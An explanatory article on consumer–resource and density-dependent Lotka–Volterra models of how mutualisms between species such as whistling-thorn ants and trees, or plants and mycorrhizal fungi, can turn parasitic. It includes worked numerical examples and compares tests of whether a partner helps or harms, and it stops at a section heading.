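# How a partner population can turn from helpful to harmful as densities and costs change: consumer–resource models of mutualism and parasitism

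## Populations that both serve and consume each other

In mutualism, populations of two species each gain from the other, while in parasitism one gains and the other loses. Many pairs of species can move between the two, and a well-studied example is the whistling thorn, *Acacia drepanolobium*, and its ants. This East African tree houses the ants in swollen, hollow thorns and feeds them nectar from glands on its leaves. When an animal starts to browse, the ants swarm onto its muzzle and bite the soft tissue. *Integrating Ecological Complexity into Our Understanding of Ant-Plant Mutualism*, Palmer and Young's review of some two decades of research, reports that elephants, which have to push their sensitive trunks into the canopy to feed, mostly attack trees with few or unaggressive ants.

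A tree with very few ants gets little of this protection. But ants also have to eat, and some trees carry as many as 90,000 workers. Holland, DeAngelis and Bronstein (2002), in *Population Dynamics and Mutualism*, explain that past a certain colony size, more ants do not further reduce the damage from herbivores, while the food the plant supplies keeps rising in proportion to the number of ants. The plant therefore does best with a colony of intermediate size. Mian, Billiard and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Two Species with Density-Dependent Interactions and Application to Mutualism*, point out that feeding a large enough colony may harm the plant more than the ants' protection helps it.

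Palmer and Brody (2013), in *Enough is enough*, changed the number of ants on whistling thorns. As ants became more abundant, protection from branch-browsing elephants and gall midges levelled off, but protection from wood-boring beetles kept rising linearly. Trees with more ants bore fewer fruits. Palmer and Brody concluded that colonies may grow larger than is best for the tree. Such colonies are not necessarily parasites, because a colony can exceed the tree's optimum and still do more good than harm. Ecologists also have several tests of gain and loss, which can disagree.

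Consumer–resource models of mutualism use equations to describe pairs like this one. They treat what a population takes from its partner separately from what it gives up, so the balance between the two can change with population sizes. Holland and DeAngelis (2010) set out the general version in *A consumer–resource approach to the density-dependent population dynamics of mutualism*. Following their model requires a few terms from population ecology.

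### Density, growth and uptake

A population's density is the number of individuals, or the amount of biomass, in a given area. M1 and M2 are the densities of the two partners. A population's per-capita growth rate is its rate of change divided by its size, or roughly what the average individual adds to the population per unit of time.

In logistic growth, the standard starting point, the per-capita growth rate falls in a straight line as the population becomes denser:

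per-capita growth rate = r − dM

Here r is the per-capita growth rate at very low density, and d measures self-limitation, the slowing of a population's growth by its own density. Holland and DeAngelis use r = 0.3 and d = 0.01 in several of their examples. Then a population at density 10 has a per-capita rate of 0.2 and gains 2 per unit of time. At density 40 the rate is −0.1 and the population loses 4 per unit of time. It settles at r/d = 30, its solo density, which is the density it reaches without its partner. This is usually called carrying capacity, but some authors also use that term for the higher density a population reaches with its partner's help. Hale and Valdovinos (2021), in *Ecological theory of mutualism*, a review of two-species models, reserve it for the solo density.

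A facultative partner has a positive solo density because it can persist alone. An obligate partner needs the other species to persist, so its intrinsic growth rate, r, is zero or negative in the equations. The whistling thorn hosts both obligate and facultative ants. *Crematogaster mimosae* appears to raise its brood only in the swollen thorns, which would make it obligate, whereas *Crematogaster sjostedti* also nests in cavities in other woody plants.

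The remaining term is the functional response, which in the study of predators describes how much one consumer eats at each density of its food. A predator eats more when prey are common, but it needs time to handle each catch and eventually it is full. Its uptake is saturating: it rises ever more slowly towards a ceiling. A common formula is

uptake = aM / (h + M)

where a is the ceiling and h is the density at which uptake reaches half of it. With a = 0.6 and h = 0.3, uptake is 0.3 at a density of 0.3, about 0.55 at a density of 3, and about 0.59 at a density of 30. The last tenfold increase adds only 9 percent. In models of mutualism M is the density of the partner, and the uptake may be of nectar or phosphorus, or of a service such as pollination.

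### How to read a phase plane

A phase plane is a graph with M1 on the horizontal axis and M2 on the vertical axis. Each point is a pair of densities, and an arrow at each point shows the direction in which the densities will change. Neither axis shows time, so one follows the arrows to see how the two populations change over time.

Suppose that both populations have the values above, r = 0.3 and d = 0.01, and that each unit of partner density adds 0.005 to the other's per-capita growth rate. M1's per-capita growth rate is then 0.3 − 0.01 M1 + 0.005 M2, which equals zero wherever M1 = 30 + 0.5 M2. These points form M1's zero-growth line, also called an isocline or nullcline. The line starts at the solo density of 30 and leans to the right because a denser partner can support a denser M1. M1 grows to the left of the line and shrinks to the right of it. M2 has a mirror-image line and grows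 below it and shrinks above it.

Neither population changes where the two lines cross, so that point is an equilibrium. Here they cross at M1 = 60 and M2 = 60, twice the density each population reaches alone. This equilibrium is stable, so the populations return to it after a small disturbance. Another equilibrium, at M1 = 30 and M2 = 0, is a saddle point, which attracts from some directions and repels in others. If M2 stays absent, M1 returns to 30 from above or below. But if even a few individuals of M2 arrive, they multiply and both populations move away from this equilibrium.

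Saddle points matter most when they lie between two outcomes. If both partners are obligate, with r = −0.3, and each unit of partner density adds 0.015, the lines cross at 60 and 60 again, but this time the crossing is a saddle. Populations that start at 50 and 50 both shrink to extinction, while populations that start at 70 and 70 both grow. A boundary called a separatrix divides the plane, running through the saddle from upper left to lower right. The starting densities that lead to the same final state form that state's basin of attraction, so all densities below the separatrix are in the basin of extinction.

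Above the boundary, both populations in these equations grow without limit. The same happens to the facultative pair if the help per unit of partner density rises from 0.005 to 0.012, because the two zero-growth lines then never meet. The theoretical ecologist Robert May called this a "silly solution", as Hale and Valdovinos recall in their history of the field.

### Why fixed coefficients cannot change sign

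The equations in these examples are Lotka–Volterra equations, in essentially the form that Gause and Witt gave them for mutualism in 1935. The effect of each species on the other is a constant coefficient, such as the 0.005 above. Two positive coefficients represent mutualism, two negative ones represent competition, and one of each represents a predator and its prey. The modeller fixes these signs in advance, so no change in density can turn a helper into a parasite, and the hundred-thousandth ant on a tree helps as much as the first. *Kinetics-based inference of environment-dependent microbial interactions and their dynamic variation* derives the coefficient as the linear term of a Taylor expansion, which is a straight-line approximation to a curved relationship around one reference state. Far from that state, the approximation may have the wrong slope or even the wrong sign. Later models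 with saturating benefits prevented unbounded growth, but saturation alone does not change the sign of the effect. Hernandez and Barradas (2003), in *Variation in the outcome of population interactions*, replaced the constant with a function of the partner's density that is positive when partners are few and negative when they are many. This function combines benefits and costs into a net effect that can change sign, but it does not track which resource passes to which species.

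### Mutualism as consumption

Holland and DeAngelis define a resource as anything, living or not, that increases its consumer's population growth over at least some range of supply. Consumers usually deplete it. Ecologists had long described predation and competition in these terms, with prey as the resource in predation and two consumers drawing on the same supply in competition. In a mutualism, a consumer exploits something its partner supplies and, in doing so, provides the partner with another resource or a service. Holland and DeAngelis classify nearly all mutualisms as bi-directional, uni-directional or indirect.

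| Class | Partners | What passes between them |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way exchange (bi-directional) | Plant and mycorrhizal fungus, which lives on its roots | The plant takes up phosphorus; the fungus takes up carbon |
| | Coral and the algae inside it | The coral takes up products of photosynthesis; the algae take up nitrogen and other nutrients |
| | Ants and the fungus they farm | The ants eat the fungus; the fungus feeds on leaves the ants collect |
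| One-way consumption (uni-directional) | Plant and pollinator | The animal eats nectar or pollen and carries pollen between flowers |
| | Plant and fruit-eating vertebrate | The animal eats fruit and disperses the seeds |
| | Lycaenid butterfly caterpillar and ant | The ant eats the caterpillar's secretions and guards it from parasitoids |
| Indirect | Müllerian mimics, such as distasteful species with a shared warning pattern | Neither feeds the other; the benefit comes through predators that avoid both |
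| | Cleaner fish and client fish | The cleaner eats parasites that live on the client |

The classes differ in which populations lose something by being consumed. In two-way exchange, each population gains from what it consumes and loses from what it supplies, so each can in principle deplete the other. In one-way consumption, only the supplier loses by being consumed. Holland and DeAngelis acknowledge that guarding a caterpillar takes up time an ant could spend foraging, but they treat this as a change in how fast the ant feeds and see no need for a separate loss term. Indirect mutualisms work through a third species, and the two-species equations do not include them.

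Ant–plant pairs can fall into more than one class. The whistling thorn and its ants are an example of one-way consumption, since the ants eat the tree's nectar and defend the tree in return. Some other plants absorb nitrogen from debris left by their resident ants, and Holland and DeAngelis classify those pairs as two-way exchange.

### Density, individual costs and the environment

A partner population may have become harmful because the densities of the two populations have changed, because each partner individual now does more harm or helps less, or because something outside the pair has changed. These causes are easy to confuse and often occur together in the field.

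When density is the cause, individual ants and trees need not change, because the pair has moved to another point on the same phase plane. In *Consumer-resource theory predicts dynamic transitions between outcomes of interspecific interactions*, Holland and DeAngelis (2009) found that simple models of this kind had several equilibria, some with both species present and some with one or both extinct, so densities alone could determine whether both species persisted. Hernandez and Barradas describe a field case involving predators rather than mutualists. At Malgas Island in South Africa, rock lobsters eat whelks. Marcus Island, four kilometres away, had the same environmental conditions but no lobsters and very many whelks. When researchers moved a thousand lobsters there, the whelks overwhelmed them and ate them all within a week.

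Costs and benefits per individual are the parameters of the equations, and changing them changes the zero-growth lines. Holland and DeAngelis obtained every combination of gain, loss and no effect for two coexisting species by varying only the parameters. The ants of the whistling thorn differ in these costs and benefits. In a four-and-a-half-year experiment that Palmer and Young describe, trees grew and reproduced more after researchers removed any of three *Crematogaster* species. Removing a fourth ant, *Tetraponera penzigi*, made no such difference. *Tetraponera* destroys the tree's nectar glands and does not tend sap-sucking scale insects, so it probably takes much less from the tree. The comparison is only suggestive, because colonies of the four species also differ in size.

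The environment can determine whether one species helps or harms another. Frederickson, Ravenscraft and colleagues (2012), in *The Direct and Ecological Costs of an Ant-Plant Symbiosis*, planted 52 saplings of the Amazonian ant-plant *Cordia nodosa* in a Peruvian forest, with or without ants and with or without most insect herbivores, and harvested them after about eleven months. Ants increased plant growth where herbivores were present but decreased it where herbivores were absent, because the plants were then supporting ants whose protection they did not need.

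In the equations, the absence of herbivores would appear as a lower benefit per ant. Environmental change and individual costs are therefore compatible explanations, since the environment helps set the costs. If a partner does harm only because it has become too dense, thinning it out may restore the old relationship, but this may not work if the zero-growth lines have shifted.

In a Kenyan exclosure that has kept out large browsers since 1995, whistling thorns produced less nectar and fewer hollow thorns. The ant *Crematogaster mimosae* defends the trees well, but its colonies shrank and neighbouring colonies of *Crematogaster sjostedti* took over their trees. According to Scientific American, the fenced trees were more than twice as likely to house *sjostedti*, which barely responds when an animal starts to feed and appears to encourage the beetles whose larvae bore into the wood.

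## Benefit curves, cost curves and the density at which they cross

As ants multiply on a whistling thorn, most of their protection levels off while the cost of feeding them keeps growing. The simplest models of a partner that turns harmful start from two such curves, one for the benefit a species receives at each density of its partner and one for the cost. If both measure changes in the species' per-capita growth rate, subtracting the cost from the benefit gives the partner's net effect.

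Suppose a colony of M thousand ants adds 0.6M/(10 + M) to a plant's per-capita growth rate by protecting it and subtracts 0.02M by feeding on it.

| Ants (thousands) | Benefit | Cost | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.100 | +0.100 |
| 7.3 | 0.253 | 0.146 | +0.107 |
| 10 | 0.300 | 0.200 | +0.100 |
| 15 | 0.360 | 0.300 | +0.060 |
| 20 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.450 | 0.600 | −0.150 |

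The net effect peaks at about 7,300 ants and reaches zero at 20,000, where the two curves cross. Between those sizes, the plant would grow faster with fewer ants but still grows faster than it would with none. Only colonies larger than 20,000 make it grow more slowly than it would without ants.

### Linear, saturating and single-peaked effects

Holland and colleagues sketched benefit and cost curves for several kinds of mutualism. The benefit is always zero when there are no partners, but the cost may not be. For a plant that fills its flowers with nectar only once, the cost is the same however many pollinators come, whereas for a plant that refills emptied flowers, the cost rises with the number of visits. Some partners inflict the cost directly. For example, yucca moth larvae eat the seeds of the plant their mothers pollinated.

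They then worked out how a population grows under three forms of net effect. In the simplest, the net effect is a straight line:

net effect = mM + a

Here m is positive and a is zero or negative. A negative a can represent a fixed cost, such as nectar that the plant makes whether or not it is consumed. The partner is then harmful while it is rare and helpful once its density passes −a/m. In nature something eventually limits the benefit, although theorists have often assumed a straight line.

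A saturating net effect has a ceiling:

net effect = γM / (1 + γM)

This is the uptake formula from the previous section with a ceiling of 1, and γ determines how quickly the effect approaches that ceiling. Pollination often saturates in this way. When pollinators are scarce, each extra one reaches many unvisited flowers, but once nearly every flower has pollen, another visitor adds almost nothing. Holland and colleagues suspected that saturating net effects are the most widespread in nature. Some of these effects are negative when partners are rare. For example, aphids feed ants honeydew, a sugary excretion, and when there are few ants, producing it may harm the aphids more than the ants' protection helps them.

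The third form rises to a peak and then declines:

net effect = γ₁M / (1 + γ₁M) − γ₂M / (1 + γ₂M), with γ₁ greater than γ₂

The first term is the benefit and the second is the cost. Both approach the same ceiling, but the benefit nears it at a lower partner density. The senita cactus of the Sonoran Desert follows this pattern. Senita moths pollinate its flowers and lay eggs in them, and a fruit that feeds a larva yields no seed. In a version of the model with exponential curves, moths at a density of x per flower pollinate a fraction 1 − e^(−4x) of the flowers, and their larvae destroy a fraction 1 − e^(−2x). The share of flowers left to set seed peaks at 25 percent, before subtracting any fruit the cactus itself aborts. This happens at about 0.35 moths per flower, when 75 percent of flowers are pollinated and larvae destroy 50 percent. At one moth per flower, pollination reaches 98 percent,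 but larvae destroy so many flowers that only 12 percent can set seed. At two moths per flower, only about 2 percent can.

Holland and colleagues warn against treating the downward slope of such a curve as antagonism. Past the peak, a denser partner population supports fewer individuals of the other species than it would at the peak, but its effect is still positive. In their single-peaked formula, the net effect never falls below zero, because the benefit term exceeds the cost term at every density.

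A population can nevertheless die out while its partner is still helping it. In their general model, the net effect enters the birth rate of a species that cannot reproduce without its partner:

per-capita growth rate = net effect − u − dM₂

where u is the death rate, M₂ is the species' own density and d is self-limitation. Take γ₁ = 0.4, γ₂ = 0.1, u = 0.1 and d = 0.01. At a partner density of 5 the net effect is at its peak of 0.33, and the species settles at a density of about 23. At a partner density of 20 the net effect is 0.22 and the species settles at about 12. At 100 the net effect is only 0.07, less than the death rate, so even a sparse population shrinks by about 3 percent per unit of time. Without any partners it would shrink by 10 percent. Removing the whole partner population would therefore speed up the extinction, while thinning it to 20 would prevent it.

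### An interaction coefficient that changes sign

High density alone does not make a partner harmful under any of these three formulas. The straight line and the saturating curve never decline, and the single-peaked curve falls towards zero without reaching it. For crowding to do net harm, the cost must either keep rising after the benefit has levelled off, as in the ant colony above, or level off at a higher value than the benefit.

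María-Josefina Hernandez made room for this in the Lotka–Volterra equations in 1998, and Hernandez and Barradas analysed the case of two facultative partners in detail. In their model the per-capita growth rate of species 1 is

r₁ (1 − M₁/K₁ + αM₂/K₁)

where K₁ is the solo density of species 1 and α is the average effect of one individual of species 2. Hernandez and Barradas replaced the constant α with an interaction function:

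α = (bM₂ − M₂²) / (1 + cM₂²)

The numerator equals M₂(b − M₂), so α is positive when the density of species 2 is below b, zero at b and negative above it. Because of the denominator, the harm per individual levels off at very high densities, where α approaches −1/c. A larger c makes the interaction less sensitive to density but does not change b, the density at which help turns into harm.

Both parameters can depend on the surroundings. If species 1 is an aphid and species 2 is an ant that guards it, b should be high where the aphid's predators are common. Where there are no predators, b might be zero, and the ants would then harm the aphids at every density.

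For b = 5 and c = 0.5, with a solo density of 1 for species 1, the function gives these values:

| Density of species 2 | α | Total effect (α × density) | Per-capita growth rate of a few newcomers of species 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 3.67 r₁ |
| 2 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 r₁ |
| 4 | 0.44 | 1.78 | 2.78 r₁ |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 r₁ |
| 5.3 | −0.11 | −0.56 | 0.44 r₁ |
| 6 | −0.32 | −1.89 | −0.89 r₁ |

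The zero-growth line of species 1 follows the total effect, M₁ = K₁ + αM₂, so it bulges outward and then bends back. Hernandez and Barradas got a similar hump with each of three other functions that change from positive to negative. The hump therefore comes from the change of sign rather than from this particular formula.

### When one species shuts the other out

At a density of 5.3, species 2 harms species 1, but newcomers of species 1 still multiply because their own intrinsic growth outweighs the harm. At a density of 6 they die out. Somewhere between these values lies the critical density, at which a few newcomers can just hold their own. To find it, set M₁ to zero in the growth equation and require the bracket to equal zero. After multiplying out, this gives

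M₂³ − (b + cK₁)M₂² − K₁ = 0

With K₁ = 1, b = 5 and c = 0.5 the equation becomes M₂³ − 5.5M₂² − 1 = 0, and its only positive solution is about 5.53. If species 2 on its own settles above that density, species 1 cannot invade.

Hernandez and Barradas compare the density each species reaches alone with the critical density at which it keeps the other from invading. If both densities are below their critical values, each species can invade when the other is established, and at least one stable state includes both. If only one species' density exceeds its critical value, that species can keep out small numbers of the other, although some starting densities may still lead to coexistence. If both exceed their critical values, stable coexistence is impossible, and the starting densities determine which species survives.

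In their example both species have a solo density of 1, far below 5.53, so they coexist. The two zero-growth lines cross three times. The crossing where both densities are 3.53 is a saddle point. The other two crossings are stable, and at each of them one species has a density of about 4.72 and the other about 1.51. In either stable state both species are denser than they would be alone, so by this comparison they are mutualists, though one gains much more than the other. If their intrinsic growth rates are equal, the species that starts out denser stays denser.

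Under this rule, better conditions can turn a helpful partner into a harmful one. Suppose that richer food or more space raises the solo density of species 2 from 1 to 6 and changes nothing else. At the higher density, species 2 does species 1 more harm than good, so newcomers of species 1 decline. Hernandez and Barradas add that a species in good conditions may have little need of its partner's help. Under poor conditions, both species remain sparse on their own, within the range where each helps the other. When both solo densities are very low, the model has stable states in which each partner reaches about ten times its solo density, which is close to an obligate mutualism.

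The argument is strongest when conditions improve for only one of the species. A species with a higher solo density is also harder to exclude, because K₁ appears in the equation for the critical density. In the example, if both solo densities rise together, they exceed the critical densities only above about 10.2. If c is 1 or more, they never do, so improving conditions equally for both species does not lead to exclusion.

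### Jumps and hysteresis

Hernandez and Barradas also tracked how the stable states changed as conditions for species 1 gradually improved. In one case they set b to 2 for the effect on species 1 and to 5 for the effect on species 2, with c = 0.5 for both and a solo density of 1 for species 2. Solving the equations with a solo density of 5 for species 1 gives two stable states with the same parameters. In one, species 2 exploits species 1, which is at about 1.2, far below its solo density, while species 2 is at 4.1. In the other, species 1 exploits species 2, and their densities are 5.3 and 0.46.

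If the pair start in the state where species 2 exploits species 1, raising the solo density of species 1 at first increases its actual density only slowly. Species 1 remains far below the density it could reach alone. At a solo density of about 7.7, the stable state meets a saddle point and both equilibria disappear. A parameter value at which this happens is called a fold. Species 1 then climbs from about 2.3 to 7.7, and species 2 dies out.

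The system shows hysteresis, meaning that reversing the improvement does not immediately restore the old state. Species 2 can return from small numbers only after the solo density of species 1 falls below 5.5, and even then it persists as the loser. It regains its former position when the solo density falls to about 4.2, at a second fold.

Hernandez and Barradas note that if the two folds are close together, small fluctuations in food or predators could drive repeated large swings in both populations. If the folds are far apart, returning to the old state might require conditions that never occur. Any unstable equilibrium in this model is a saddle point, which rules out lasting cycles, so every path still ends at an equilibrium. In *Dynamics of transitions in population interactions*, Lara and Rebaza (2012) likewise showed that their model of shifting interactions has no periodic solutions.

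Hernandez and Barradas applied these results to the lobsters and whelks of the two South African islands. Something had wiped out the lobsters on Marcus Island, and the whelks then multiplied to the density they reach without lobsters. If that density is above the critical value, lobsters arriving in small numbers cannot re-establish themselves. The loss of the lobsters might have pushed the system into another basin of attraction, or the improved conditions for whelks might have moved it past a fold. Hernandez and Barradas call the interpretation speculative, and they did not fit the curves to data from the islands.

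An interaction can change from parasitism to mutualism even when the densities of the two species barely change. Suppose that predators of species 1 become more common while its food becomes scarcer. Its density alongside species 2 may stay about the same, because it benefits more from protection. But the density it would reach alone falls from above that level to below it, so species 2 now raises the density of species 1 instead of lowering it.

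### Simpler versions and Zhang's quadratic peak

*Spatiotemporal dynamics in variable population interactions with density-dependent interaction coefficients* (Hernandez, 2008) uses the simplest function that changes sign, the straight line α = b − cM, so help turns into harm when the density M exceeds b/c. The two species can coexist as mutualists or as victim and exploiter, but they cannot stably coexist as competitors, each doing worse than it would alone.

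Hernandez then connected two habitat patches by migration. In one example, species 2 exploited species 1 in the first patch. When part of the species 2 population began to emigrate, the stable outcome became mutualism, because emigration kept species 2 at a lower density, where it did less harm. Migration also allowed the two species to coexist as competitors in some patches, which cannot happen in the model when a patch is isolated.

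Zhang (2003), in *Mutualism or cooperation among competitors promotes coexistence and competitive ability*, started from competition instead. The standard competition equations allow two species to coexist only if each limits itself more than it limits the other. Zhang supposed that competitors might help each other while they are sparse, and gave them parabolic zero-growth lines. The per-capita growth rate of species 1 is

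R₁ [c₁ − M₁ − a₁(M₂ − b₁)²]

Here b₁ is the density of species 2 at which species 1 does best, c₁ is the density species 1 reaches at that peak, and a₁ determines how steeply its density falls on either side of that peak. With a₁ = 0.1, b₁ = 5 and c₁ = 12.5, species 1 settles at a density of 10 when alone and at 12.5 when species 2 has a density of 5. It returns to 10 when species 2 reaches a density of 10, twice b₁, and beyond that it does worse than alone.

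Hale and Valdovinos object that the parameters of Zhang's model have no ecological interpretation, which makes it hard to tell which of its many outcomes matter in nature. Expanding the square partly addresses this objection. As long as species 1 can live alone, the equation is the same as Hernandez's with a straight-line interaction function. The solo density of species 1 is c₁ − a₁b₁², and each individual of species 2 has an effect of 2a₁b₁ − a₁M₂, which starts positive and falls steadily as species 2 becomes denser. The same model can therefore describe mutualists that become harmful when crowded or competitors that help each other when sparse.

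A related model combines Lotka–Volterra equations for cooperation with those for predator and prey. According to *A mutualism-parasitism system modeling host and parasite with mutualism at low density*, mutualism at low density makes coexistence easier and increases host production.

### What the curves assume

These models show what follows if a partner's effect changes sign, but the modeller assumes that change from the start. Hernandez and Barradas left out separate equations for benefits and costs because they thought these would make the model needlessly cumbersome. As a result, different pairs of benefit and cost curves can give the same net effect. If a drought cut a tree's nectar by half, the ants would take less from the tree but might also defend it less, and we couldn't work out from the function how b and c should change.

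The direction of the change is also an assumption. Hernandez and Barradas considered only partners that help when sparse and harm when dense. The aphids that lose more in honeydew than they gain from a few ants follow the opposite pattern, at least at low ant densities.

In these interaction functions, the average effect of a partner depends only on the partner's density. A thousand ants would have the same average effect on a tree population whether they lived on ten trees or a hundred. Hernandez and Barradas acknowledge that some interactions may depend on the densities of both populations. The senita model includes both, because the effect there depends on the number of moths per flower.

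Subtracting costs from benefits also requires measuring both in the same unit. For the senita cactus, both can be counted in fruit, but Holland and colleagues point out that other mutualists may benefit in one measure, such as survival, and incur costs in another, such as time or energy.

Field data suggest that relationships that change direction are common, but the data do not show why. Hernandez (2021), in *The Big Ifs in The Outcomes of Species Interactions*, argues that condition-dependent outcomes are closer to the norm than the exception. Hanusch, He and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Frequency and Distribution of Ecological Non-monotonicity*, compared the abundances of plants, fungi and bacteria, along with soil conditions, on 135 plots in front of a retreating Austrian glacier. Up to 59 percent of the statistically significant associations were non-monotonic, meaning that they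 did not consistently rise or fall.

However, those associations between abundances do not measure the effect of one species on another. Two species that never interact can produce a humped pattern if they prefer slightly different conditions along the same gradient. Hanusch and colleagues write that the mechanisms behind such patterns are not fully understood and probably differ from case to case. To explain the shape of a particular net-effect curve, a model would have to derive the benefit and the cost from what each partner takes and supplies.

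## Three tests of whether a partner helps or harms

In the ant example above, a colony of 15,000 ants adds 0.06 to the plant's per-capita growth rate, but a smaller colony would add more. Whether these ants are helping depends on the alternative: a slightly smaller colony, no ants at all today, or a plant population that has lived without ants for many generations. Ecologists use all three comparisons to decide whether an interaction is mutualism or parasitism.

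Let f(H, P) be the per-capita growth rate of one population, the host, when its own density is H and its partner's density is P. The partner counts as helpful if the condition in the second column holds.

| Test | Condition | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | ∂f/∂P > 0: a few more partners raise the host's growth rate | Add a few partners and measure the host's growth at once |
| Net-contribution | f(H, P) − f(H, 0) > 0: the host grows faster than it would at the same density with no partners | Remove all partners from some plots and compare growth before host densities change |
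| Long-term | The host's equilibrium density with the partner exceeds its solo density | Grow the host with and without the partner until densities settle, then compare them |

The marginal test is also called the pulse criterion because the experimenter adds partners only once. Mian and colleagues use it to divide the phase plane into regions of mutualism and parasitism. They call a whole model mutualistic if each species gains from extra partners in at least one region, even if the two regions do not overlap. They accept that "reciprocal parasitism" may better describe two species that never both gain at the same time.

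The net-contribution test uses the net effect from the previous section. A small net effect can be the sum of large opposing effects. Ansari, Sambamoorthy and colleagues (2026), in *Quartet*, separated these opposing effects for pairs of mouth bacteria, using growth rates from computer models of their metabolism. *Streptococcus mutans* grew at 0.94 per hour alone but at 0.52 alongside *Streptococcus parasanguinis*, a net effect of −0.42. Ansari and colleagues first set aside the nutrients that *S. parasanguinis* would need to reach its observed growth rate by itself. *S. mutans* could have grown at only 0.20 on the remainder, which puts the harm from competition at about 0.74. They attributed the other 0.32 of its growth to substances that *S. parasanguinis* releases and *S. mutans* consumes. Unlike the net effect, these estimates of harm and benefit depend on the hypothetical division of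 the nutrients.

### A fungus that feeds a plant and feeds on it

Neuhauser and Fargione (2004), in *A mutualism–parasitism continuum model and its application to plant–mycorrhizae interactions*, built a model in which the tests give different answers. They started from equations for a predator and its prey, then allowed the predator to benefit the prey. In their application the prey is a plant and the predator is the mycorrhizal fungus on its roots, which supplies phosphorus and takes carbon. H and P are the densities of plant and fungus, both in biomass, since nobody can count individual fungi in the soil:

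dH/dt = rH(1 − H/(K + gP)) − aHP

dP/dt = bHP − dP(1 + eP)

Without the fungus, the plant grows logistically at an initial rate r to its solo density K. Each unit of fungus adds g (γ in Neuhauser and Fargione) to the density at which crowding would stop the plant's growth, but also lowers the plant's per-capita growth rate by a, because the fungus takes carbon. In the second equation, b is the fungus's growth per unit of plant, d is its death rate when sparse (in earlier sections, d stood for self-limitation), and e determines how much crowding raises that death rate. Neuhauser and Fargione assume that K is greater than d/b, so a little fungus can always establish itself among plants at their solo density.

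To find the plant's zero-growth line, divide the first equation by H and set the result to zero:

H = (K + gP)(1 − aP/r)

The first bracket rises with fungal density and the second falls. Multiplied out, this becomes

H = K + (g − aK/r)P − (ag/r)P²

With H on the horizontal axis, the curve is a parabola lying on its side. It bulges to the right and then bends back. It turns where its slope with respect to P is zero:

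g − aK/r − 2(ag/r)P = 0, so P = r/(2a) − K/(2g)

When the pair is on the line, adding a little fungus makes the plant grow if the fungus's density is below this turning point and shrink if it is above. At equilibrium, the fungus therefore passes the marginal test only if its density is below the turning point.

The parabola is symmetric, so it returns to H = K at P = r/a − K/g, which is twice the density at the turning point and is the threshold for the long-term test. If the fungus settles between these two densities, it is a mutualist by the long-term test but a parasite by the marginal test.

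### One equilibrium, two answers

In one example, Neuhauser and Fargione set g = 5, r = 2, a = 0.3, b = 3 and d = e = 1. On soil where the plant's density when growing alone is 2, the turning point is at P = 3.13, and twice that is 6.27. The fungus's zero-growth line, H = (1 + P)/3, crosses the plant's line at H = 2.39 and P = 6.18.

The plant is denser than it would be alone, so the fungus is a mutualist by the long-term test. But at this equilibrium an extra unit of fungus would lower the plant's per-capita growth rate by about 0.28, so it is a parasite by the marginal test. If someone could hold the fungus at the turning point, the plant would settle at 9.36, almost four times its density at the natural equilibrium.

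The net-contribution test compares the fungus's whole benefit, the relief from crowding, with its whole cost:

net contribution = rH(1/K − 1/(K + gP)) − aP

Here the benefit is 2.25 and the cost is 1.85, so the fungus contributes +0.39. On soil where the plant alone would reach a density of 3, the plant settles at 2.40 and the fungus at 6.20, both close to their earlier densities. The benefit falls to 1.46 while the cost barely changes, at 1.86. The plant would now do better alone, and the fungus is a parasite by all three tests.

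The net-contribution and long-term tests always agree at an equilibrium of this model. The plant's growth rate there is zero, so the fungus makes a positive contribution only if the plant would shrink without it. Under logistic growth, a plant alone shrinks only if it is above its solo density, which is the condition for passing the long-term test.

These two tests can also disagree away from equilibrium. Suppose the plants on the poorer soil are just getting established, with H = 0.2 and P = 1. The fungus helps by relieving crowding, but plants this sparse are hardly crowded, so the benefit is only 0.14, while the cost is 0.30. The fungus therefore slows their growth now, even though the plants will eventually be denser with it than without it.

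The tests disagree in this model because the benefit and cost change with density in different ways. *Towards a theory of microbially-mediated invasion encompassing parasitism and mutualism* models plants or other hosts and their microbes, and multiplies the benefit and cost by the same function of density. The sign of each partner's net effect is therefore the same at all densities, and all three tests agree whenever the two populations settle into coexistence.

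### Why richer soil can make the fungus a parasite

In the example above, the fungus becomes so dense that it is a parasite by the marginal test however poor the soil. The results of both tests change with soil fertility if crowding limits the fungus more strongly, with e = 10 instead of 1 and the other values unchanged.

| Plant's solo density, K | Plant density with fungus | Fungal density | Turning point | Effect of an extra unit of fungus | Net contribution |
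|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.19 | 2.66 | 3.13 | +0.09 | +7.19 |
| 5 | 10.93 | 3.18 | 2.83 | −0.05 | +2.37 |
| 20 | 14.69 | 4.31 | 1.33 | −0.21 | −0.53 |

By all three tests, the fungus is a mutualist on the poorest soil and a parasite on the richest. The switch occurs at a solo density of about 3.6 under the marginal test and about 13.5 under the long-term test. Neuhauser and Fargione found that the marginal result always switches first as soil becomes richer.

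The effect of an extra unit of fungus on the plant's per-capita growth rate is

rgH/(K + gP)² − a

The first term is the benefit and a is the cost. Richer soil raises K, so the same addition of nutrients makes less difference to crowding. The plants also become denser, which increases the benefit, but not enough to compensate. The cost stays the same because each unit of fungus still takes the same amount of carbon from each plant. Denser plants also support more fungus, so P rises as the turning point falls.

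### Why a more generous fungus can fail the marginal test

A fungus that supplies more nutrients is always more of a mutualist by the long-term test, but by the marginal test it can become a parasite again. This example keeps K = 2 and e = 10 and varies only g, the benefit per unit of fungus. At g = 0.2, the plant settles at 1.94, slightly below its solo density, and the fungus is a parasite by all three tests. At g = 5, the fungus is a mutualist by all three. At g = 20, the plant reaches 18.9, more than nine times its solo density, but an extra unit of fungus would lower the plant's per-capita growth rate by 0.24.

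When g is very large, the fungus relieves nearly all the crowding, and the plant's equation approaches

dH/dt = rH − aHP

Each added unit of fungus then brings almost no benefit but still takes just as much carbon. The dense plants also support a dense fungal population, which settles at 5.56 in the example, well above the turning point of 3.28. Losing some of the fungus would help the plants, but losing all of it would harm them severely.

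This result depends partly on the model's assumption that each unit of fungus raises the plant density the soil can support by the same amount, with no upper limit. In a real field, water, light or another nutrient would eventually limit the plants, however much phosphorus the fungus supplied.

### When a cheater joins the fungus

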